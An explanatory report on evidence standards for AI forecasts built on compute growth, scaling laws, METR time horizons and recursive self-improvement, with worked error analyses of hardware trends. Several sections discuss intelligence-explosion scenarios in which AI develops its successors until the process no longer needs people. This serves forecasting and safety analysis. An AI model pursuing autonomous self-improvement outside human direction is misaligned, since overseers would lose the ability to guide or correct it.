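# Evidence standards for AI forecasts based on compute trends and recursive self-improvement

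## What do these forecasts claim?

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with decimals. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Forecasters extend this trend to estimate when there will be enough compute that AI could do some important kind of work, and many add that AI will then speed up its own development. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a discussion in which the forecast dates for AI of roughly human ability range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

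Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development used to concern only hypothetical machines, but AI companies now give much of their development work to their own systems. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude models write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase.

### The four claims

A complete forecast of this kind chains four claims together:

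1. The inputs to AI (chips, spending, better methods) grow at a steady rate.
2. More input gives more ability.
3. Ability crosses a stated threshold at some date.
4. Beyond that threshold, AI speeds up its own development.

The inputs in the first claim are hardware and ideas. Researchers measure the ideas as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method matches last year's result with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, including threefold for the early stage of training and tenfold for the whole process. If compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute would grow either twelvefold or fortyfold, a wide gap in a claim that the later ones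 depend on.

For the second claim, forecasters rely on scaling laws, which are fitted relations between a model's compute, size or data and its prediction error, roughly how badly it guesses the next word of a text. They also need a measure of what a model can do, because prediction error doesn't measure ability. One such measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard tests into a single scale. In the relation that Cunningham and colleagues fit, the ECI rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much less capable model that Anthropic released in February 2025.

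Someone has to choose the threshold in the third claim, because the trend doesn't determine it. Anthropic reports that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take people 12 hours. If the trend holds, in 2027 AI systems will be able to do tasks that take people several weeks, but they might not be able to do a researcher's job. This forecast plots ability directly against time instead of using the first two claims. It still depends on them, since few people would expect the doubling to continue if chips and spending stopped growing. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that their exponentials may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, though they think this is unlikely.

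Unlike the other three claims, which extend measured trends, the fourth predicts a change in the process that produced those trends.

The claims can fail separately, as two invented forecasts show:

- Forecast A: "Training compute will grow fourfold a year, and a model with 10,000 times today's compute will do any job that a person can do on a laptop, so we will have one in about seven years."
- Forecast B: "Within a year of that model, AI will make ten further years' worth of progress."

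If compute only doubles each year, the wait in Forecast A stretches to about 13 years, but its guess about the threshold may still be right. Or compute could grow on schedule and produce a model that does better on every test, yet still cannot run a project unsupervised. In that case the inputs and the rise in ability were as predicted and the threshold was wrong. And Forecast A could be right in every detail while Forecast B fails, say because experiments still take months to run. Forecast A needs the first three claims and Forecast B needs all four, so a success for A is not a success for B. If each claim had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, A would have a 51% chance and B a 41% chance. (Either event could still come about by some route that the forecaster never thought of.)

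*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the premises of Bio Anchors, a well-known forecast from 2020, were "impressively correct" but that the date it predicted was about twenty years too late.

### Where the forecasts come from

The two ideas behind these forecasts, compute trends and recursive self-improvement, both date from 1965. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, noted that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He thought this "more probable than not" within the twentieth century (quoted on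 organism.earth). The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) combined the two ideas in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines across the twentieth century, predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023, and expected each generation of technology to speed up the development of the next. He added that such hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report used the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model focused on the transition to such AI, and estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario covering the whole sequence from compute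 growth to recursive self-improvement.

### Words with several meanings

People who argue about the fourth claim often use the same words for different things, especially "recursive self-improvement." In the broad sense, it means that AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. Many older technologies have done something similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Anthropic reserves the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Other writers use it to mean acceleration, whether or not people stay involved. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way in the broad sense, but not in Anthropic's. The broad sense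 is the better default, if only because Anthropic's sense can be called "full automation."

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the muddle by asking about self-sustaining acceleration: progress that keeps getting faster even when outside inputs such as staff and hardware stop growing. The condition about outside inputs matters a great deal, and Kurzweil's own equations show why. They make computing power V proportional to knowledge W, and make knowledge accumulate at a rate proportional to computing power:

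V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

In the solution, knowledge grows exponentially at a constant rate, c₁c₂, even though it feeds back into itself. Kurzweil gets a rising growth rate only by also assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially. The model therefore includes recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but not self-sustaining acceleration.

"Intelligence explosion" has at least three meanings. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean a mathematical event in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who were given a third definition: each generation of AI builds a better one faster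 than the last, until the process no longer needs people.

To see how much depends on this, suppose a company makes ten years of progress in six months without adding staff or chips. The pace rises throughout the six months, then slows again. People still choose the experiments.

| Term | What has to happen | Does the imagined case count? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, broad sense | AI helps to make better AI, which then helps more | Yes |
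| Recursive self-improvement, Anthropic | AI develops its successor with full autonomy | No, people still choose the experiments |
| Self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues | Progress gets faster without growth in outside inputs | Yes, for six months |
| Intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues | Years of progress fit into months or less | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion, Field and colleagues | Each generation arrives faster, and the process stops needing people | No |
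| Intelligence explosion, Cunningham and colleagues | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | No |

The most useful of the three meanings of "intelligence explosion" is "years into months", because even a finite speed-up of that size would have most of the consequences people hope for or fear.

Two quantities help make the fourth claim precise. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's or developer's output. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was about fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The returns to research effort, which economists write as r, are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produces it. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to be tripling every year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Chan and colleagues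 explain that once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1, provided that nothing else limits it. A large uplift does not imply a high r, because tools could make every researcher four times as productive in a field where each new discovery is far harder than the last.

### Kinds of evidence

Moore's forecast is simple enough to illustrate each kind of evidence that a forecaster can offer, from the weakest to the strongest.

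Expert judgement is the weakest evidence when it comes with nothing outsiders can inspect. Moore saw "no reason to believe" that the doubling would not stay nearly constant for ten years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Both men's inside knowledge of their industries counts for something, but outsiders can check a probability like Clark's only by the expert's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives a 60% chance to each of a hundred events, about sixty of them happen. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. Informed people also disagree. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth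 in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%.

A fit to past data is a little better, because anyone can check it. Moore drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But many different curves pass close to five points. An exponential, for example, looks almost the same as an S-curve until the S-curve starts to flatten.

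A hindcast tests a forecasting method on a past period, using only data available before that period. For example, someone could apply Moore's method to the points up to 1962 and forecast 1964. This is a harder test than fitting a line to all the points, because the later points aren't used to draw the line. But whoever runs the hindcast already knows what happened in 1964, and can drop the methods that fail without reporting them.

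A tested mechanism is an explanation of why the trend should continue, with links that people have checked by other means. Moore had part of one. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows a quarter of a million components per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were usually an inch or more across. This calculation doesn't depend on the five points, and it showed that the chip was possible, though not that anybody would make one by 1975. For AI, Anthropic runs a comparable check on one link in the fourth claim by asking each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.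 These results are strong evidence that AI can do this step of the research. But the test's goal and scoring are set in advance, so it doesn't show whether the entire loop gets faster, which is harder to establish.

The strongest evidence is a prospective test, in which a forecaster publishes a forecast before the outcome and someone scores it afterwards. Moore published his figure of 65,000 ten years ahead, so he could not have tuned his method to the data that would test it. The drawbacks are that long-range forecasts take years to score, and that a success supports only the kind of claim tested. Moore's figure could support the claim about inputs, but not the claim that AI will speed up its own development. When a forecast goes far beyond anything on record, a well-tested mechanism may be better evidence than a series of successful short-range predictions.

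### Three standards

How much of this evidence is enough depends on whether someone wants to take the forecast seriously, state a probability for it or act on it. People in this debate regularly answer an argument about one of these with an argument about another. For example, a critic shows that a forecaster's date has no sound basis and concludes that the idea deserves no attention. A supporter replies that the stakes are enormous, which is a reason to prepare but does not make the event more likely.

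Taking a claim seriously requires the least support, only a coherent mechanism and no decisive evidence against it. Chan and colleagues make this kind of case for an intelligence explosion. They describe a "coherent pathway" to one, call the evidence preliminary, and conclude that the possibility warrants "serious further attention".

A probability needs more, usually starting with a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter on AI, suggests averaging three to five similar cases. For the fourth claim, the obvious class is other industries, but their record counts against an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Someone who expects an explosion will answer that AI could do AI research, whereas tractors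 never did agricultural research. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the forecaster with few or no past cases, so the probability has to come from a model whose parameters are uncertain.

Whether to act depends on costs as well as probabilities. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how far they have automated their research. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development, which would cost vastly more. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 if the feared event came. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the event is above 1%, so two people who put that chance at 10% and 40% would both take it. If the measure costs 30, the threshold rises to 30%, and only the second person would.

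## How far ahead can hardware trends be trusted?

The claim that inputs grow steadily is the easiest of the four to check against history, because many industries have yearly records of what their products cost. If trends in those records usually continued, a forecaster has some reason to extend the trend in compute too. The records also show how quickly the errors in such forecasts grow with the length of the forecast.

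### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and made forecasts using a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost changes by about the same percentage every year.

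People usually apply Moore's law by drawing a straight line through the logarithm of the cost, and treat a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n_t is the random shock in year t, with standard deviation K. Suppose a factory fire makes a chip 20% more expensive than expected. If costs follow a fixed line, the chip's cost should return to that line next year. In a random walk, next year's fall starts from the higher price, so the 20% stays unless a later shock cancels it. Shocks therefore accumulate, and forecast errors grow the further ahead we forecast, even if we know the drift exactly.

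Farmer and Lafond measured forecast errors by running hindcasts. For each year in each series, they estimated μ and K from the five latest yearly changes, then forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. A close fit to past data would have been much weaker evidence of accuracy, because earlier research they cite found that error bars based on the scatter around a fitted line are too narrow.

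The errors grew the further ahead the forecast looked, roughly as a random walk predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version of that model predicts. Unusually good years tended to follow one another, as did unusually bad ones. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for this carry-over, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors across nearly the whole 20 years. The match is partly due to their choosing θ to fit the errors, though they used one value for all 20 forecast lengths. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

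The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

### How fast the errors grow

The size of the error follows from a short derivation. A forecaster with m past yearly changes takes their average, μ̂, as the drift, and adds μ̂τ to today's value to forecast τ years ahead. The error is then

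error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

The first part comes from getting the drift wrong. An average of m independent changes, each with variance K², has variance K²/m. The same mistake enters every year of the forecast, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m. The second part is the sum of τ future shocks, with variance K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

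variance of error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Over short distances the future shocks dominate. Once τ is larger than m, the error in the drift dominates.

As an illustration, if K = 0.3 and there are ten past changes, the standard deviation at five years is 0.3 × √7.5 = 0.82. This is on a log scale, so it corresponds to a factor of e^0.82, or about 2.3, in either direction. At ten years the standard deviation is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, or a factor of 3.8. The outcome should fall within one standard deviation about two times in three.

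These large errors in a quantity can produce small errors in a date. If the quantity grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, its natural logarithm rises by 1.50 a year, so an error of 0.82 in the logarithm moves the date by 0.55 years and an error of 1.34 moves it by 0.9 years. This is why forecasts based on compute can sound precise, but the precision depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

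| Assumptions (m = 10, growth of 4.5 times a year) | Error at five years | Error at ten years |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0.3, independent shocks | 2.3 times, 0.55 years | 3.8 times, 0.9 years |
| K = 0.3, carry-over of θ = 0.63 | 2.9 times, 0.7 years | 5.9 times, 1.2 years |
| K = 0.7, independent shocks | 6.8 times, 1.3 years | 23 times, 2.1 years |
| K = 1.2, independent shocks | 27 times, 2.2 years | 214 times, 3.6 years |

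The larger values of K are included because faster-improving technologies were also noisier. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relation, and extending them to 4.5 times a year gives a K of about 0.7 or 1.2. That is a long extrapolation, because the fastest-improving technology they studied was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. K = 1.2 is therefore not a measurement for AI, but K = 0.3 is only an assumption too. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same ten changes, which raises the average squared error by a further 29% when errors are scaled by the estimated K.

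### When the trend itself changes

Every row of that table assumes constant drift. Farmer and Lafond didn't model changes in drift, but the drift did change for some of their technologies, which made the measured errors larger. The method therefore allows for breaks of the usual size, but not for a trend that stops.

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, is an example. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor affects its speed and power use. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. If every length shrinks to 70%, C and V can fall to 70% as well, and the clock can run about 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then uses half the power on half the area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter. This relation, known as Dennard scaling, stopped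 holding around 2005. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because low-voltage transistors leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrink and increase in clock speed would double the heat from each square millimetre.

Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a 115-fold rise. At the same growth rate, they would have reached about 440 gigahertz in 2019, but they ran at 5 gigahertz. If clock speed had been as noisy as transistor costs, for which Farmer and Lafond measured a noise level of K = 0.24, the simple formula would put this miss at 3.4 standard deviations, which should almost never happen. Because clock speed is a hand-picked example, it shows how large a break can be but not how often breaks happen.

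Transistor counts kept rising after 2005, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. The trend in calculations per dollar therefore changed much less than the trend in clock speed. Kurzweil's curve of calculations per dollar covered relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he argued that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it.

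Kurzweil had a point about computing in general, since Farmer and Lafond cite two studies in which computers improved even faster than exponentially over long periods. But he chose his measure and his 49 machines in 2001, when he already knew which technologies had succeeded. A forecaster in 1990 had to choose between clock speed and transistor count without knowing that only transistor count would keep growing. A series chosen because it has been exponential so far will look smooth partly because of how it was chosen.

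AI forecasters have the same freedom to switch measures. If growth in training compute slows, they could track the compute used to run finished models instead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A forecaster may have good reasons to switch, but one who does so after the first series has slowed should still count the original forecast as a miss.

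### Cost and cumulative production

Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, says that it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and explained why the two laws usually perform about equally well. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, it doubles at regular intervals, so under Wright's law cost also falls by a constant percentage each year, and the formula for the error is the same for both laws. Production of most of the products grew exponentially and fairly smoothly.

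Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose cumulative output doubles every year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Both laws then predict a 20% fall each year. If demand weakens and the next doubling takes three years, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 7% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 20%. A slowdown in AI spending might therefore limit computing power in two ways, since companies would buy fewer chips and each chip would also improve more slowly.

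Wright's law is harder to use than this suggests. Lafond and colleagues used the true figures for later production in their hindcasts, but a real forecaster would have to guess them. Falling costs may also raise production, rather than the other way around, because cheaper products sell more. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that different defensible ways of setting up the calculation give materially different projections from the same assumed learning rate.

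Forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws have nevertheless been more accurate than expert judgement in at least one direct comparison. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared probability ranges that experts had previously given for the costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from the two laws, starting from various past years. The models' ranges included the actual 2019 cost more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is hard to justify given that record.

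All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and markets, so a break in a trend can speed up progress as well as slow it. They cautioned, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that they had studied a single period and a group of related technologies. Because the six technologies all benefited from the same policies, they provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

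Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's design than when asked to forecast its cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked specialists how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used the answers to estimate how fast its cost would fall. In tests on solar and wind power, 83 to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. For a technology with a good price record, a forecaster should start from the trend and give wide ranges.

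### Why training compute is a weaker case

These studies tested quantities like chip cost. Training compute is different because it also depends on how many chips a company buys and how long it runs them. Epoch AI's latest estimates separate some of these factors.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for training leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
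| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |

The first three rows, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), are consistent with each other, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured 5. On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets account for a little over three quarters of the growth in training compute, and better chips for about a quarter. This split is rough because the figures cover different periods.

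Unlike progress in chip design, which isn't lost once made, a company's spending can be cut in a single quarter. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, capital spending by the largest cloud companies fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rose to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. A model that assumes random shocks around a constant drift describes this series poorly.

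Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for three more years would have been about 14 times too high. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

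The data are also less certain than the neat growth rates imply. Epoch AI's 90% range for growth in training compute is four to six times a year. Compounded over ten years, the two ends differ by a factor of nearly 60. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain. Chip companies don't consistently publish exact sales, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

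### Can the growth continue?

For the next two years or so, forecasters can look at data centers already under construction, which are better evidence than a trend. Companies need about two years to build a data center that draws a gigawatt, as much power as roughly a million US homes use, so much of the capacity for 2028 is visible in permits and satellite images. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is below the recent trend. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. A different site may overtake Hyperion.

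Money has been easier to find than many people expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Lenders also had protection from Broadcom, which helps make the chips and agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that investors committed to the chip purchase. Investors in the remaining $4.5 billion, who lack that protection and are repaid after the others, asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

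The leading AI companies could also take a larger share of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Training compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which can continue only while the share left for other uses shrinks. If the three companies' compute grew fivefold a year and the total grew 3.3-fold, they would be using every AI chip in the world by about spring 2029. Training runs could then still grow faster than the chip supply for a while, but only by taking compute from the companies' experiments and paying customers.

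Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth even sooner. Training time for leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of around nine months by about 2027. A company considering a longer run does better to start later, with better chips and methods. Once training time stops growing, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless companies add chips faster to compensate.

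Hardware trends also depend on continued funding. The Next Web (2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that capital spending at five large technology companies was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow or draw on savings. They could do this for years if the investments pay off, so the crossover is a warning sign rather than a strict limit. The size of the economy is a firmer limit. Computing infrastructure took 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that investment grew 70% a year and GDP 5%, the share would pass 10% around 2030.

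Forecasters disagree about how soon compute scaling will slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argued that uncertain returns would push investors towards smaller steps and that larger projects would take longer to finish. On its November 2026 dashboard, however, Epoch says the trends appear set to continue through 2030. The jump in AI revenue since 2025 has weakened the argument about returns, but the argument about construction time still holds. Wall Street's consensus forecast is for spending to stay almost flat from 2027 to 2030, at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year. That forecast deserves little weight, because the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

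The best reading of this evidence is that training compute will keep growing quickly through 2028, probably by less than fivefold a year, and that nobody can say much about the rate after that. To see what this does to dates, take the 10,000-fold increase in Forecast A:

| What happens to growth in training compute | Yearly growth | Wait for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5 times | 5.7 years |
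| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 7 years |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales have since 2024 | 2.5 times | 10 years |
| Budgets stop growing and only chips improve | 1.49 times | 23 years |

The last row is an extreme case, and even the third is far from certain. But the first and third rows differ by more than four years, while the random-walk formula with K = 0.3 gave an error of about half a year at that distance. Past 2028, the date when compute reaches 10,000 times today's level depends mainly on how much companies choose to spend, so a forecaster who gives a date should state the yearly budgets it requires.

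## Does more computing power predict what AI can do?

Suppose a company gets the chips and money to train a model with 10,000 times today's compute. Forecast A assumes this model could do any job a person can do on a laptop. Whether that is true depends on how compute affects ability, which scaling laws only partly describe.

### Scaling laws

A language model's prediction error is lower the more probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their errors with this formula:

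L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a company with a fixed budget C has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The choice with the lowest error makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). With those values in the formula, both removable parts of the error fall at the same rate:

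L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.15)

Ten times the compute therefore leaves about 70% of the removable error, and 10,000 times leaves about a quarter. To use 10,000 times the compute, the company would need a model about 64 times larger and 156 times as much text, and it's doubtful that so much good text exists. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that companies now rely on heavily, in which models practise tasks and get a reward for success.

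Even if the formula held all the way to 10,000 times, we couldn't use it to predict which tasks the model could do. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99.5%, 78% of the time. Accuracy on each step improves smoothly, but someone watching only the finished task would see almost no success and then a sudden jump. The error is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task.

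Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined existing results and found that performance on a task followed a simple fitted law in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the error on a different collection of text, could change the pattern completely. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the 39% figure may not apply to those, but a forecaster can't assume that performance on any given task will follow the law.

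### One scale from many tests

Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps, which is one reason to use the ECI. It combines 37 benchmarks (standard tests of AI), according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones get nearly everything right. The ECI joins old and new benchmarks using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

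score = σ(a_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI picks the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale, so the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

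The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a model that scores 143 isn't "10% better" than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score Epoch AI fixed at 130 to set the scale. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a gain of 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, Forecast A's model would gain 60 points, nearly four times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be an enormous improvement, but nobody knows what score a model would need to do any job that can be done on a laptop.

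The rate at which compute turns into ability can also change. Time horizons once grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as compute, according to research cited in *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post. In 2024 and 2025 they grew about tenfold a year, although compute costs weren't rising faster than before. The ECI's growth sped up at around the same time. The post attributes this to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which gave them a new way to turn compute into ability. If so, a forecaster in 2023 who knew exactly how compute would grow would still have underestimated the models of 2025.

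Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other work may not have seen the same gains. The measured trend therefore depends on which benchmarks are used. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was well ahead of trend on Anthropic's internal version of the index but about on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale.

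### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon has the advantage of a unit that people understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. The version that METR adopted in January 2026 works like this:

1. METR collects 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or fail.
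2. Skilled professionals try the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
3. An AI system tries each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

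p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore be unreliable on tasks that take a person an afternoon.

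A time horizon of two hours means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI itself usually finishes much faster. The success rate is an average, and it varies widely between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would usually be faster.

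### How solid are the numbers?

The weakest part of METR's time horizon estimates is the data on how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The experts' values are also very noisy, and METR estimates that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length.

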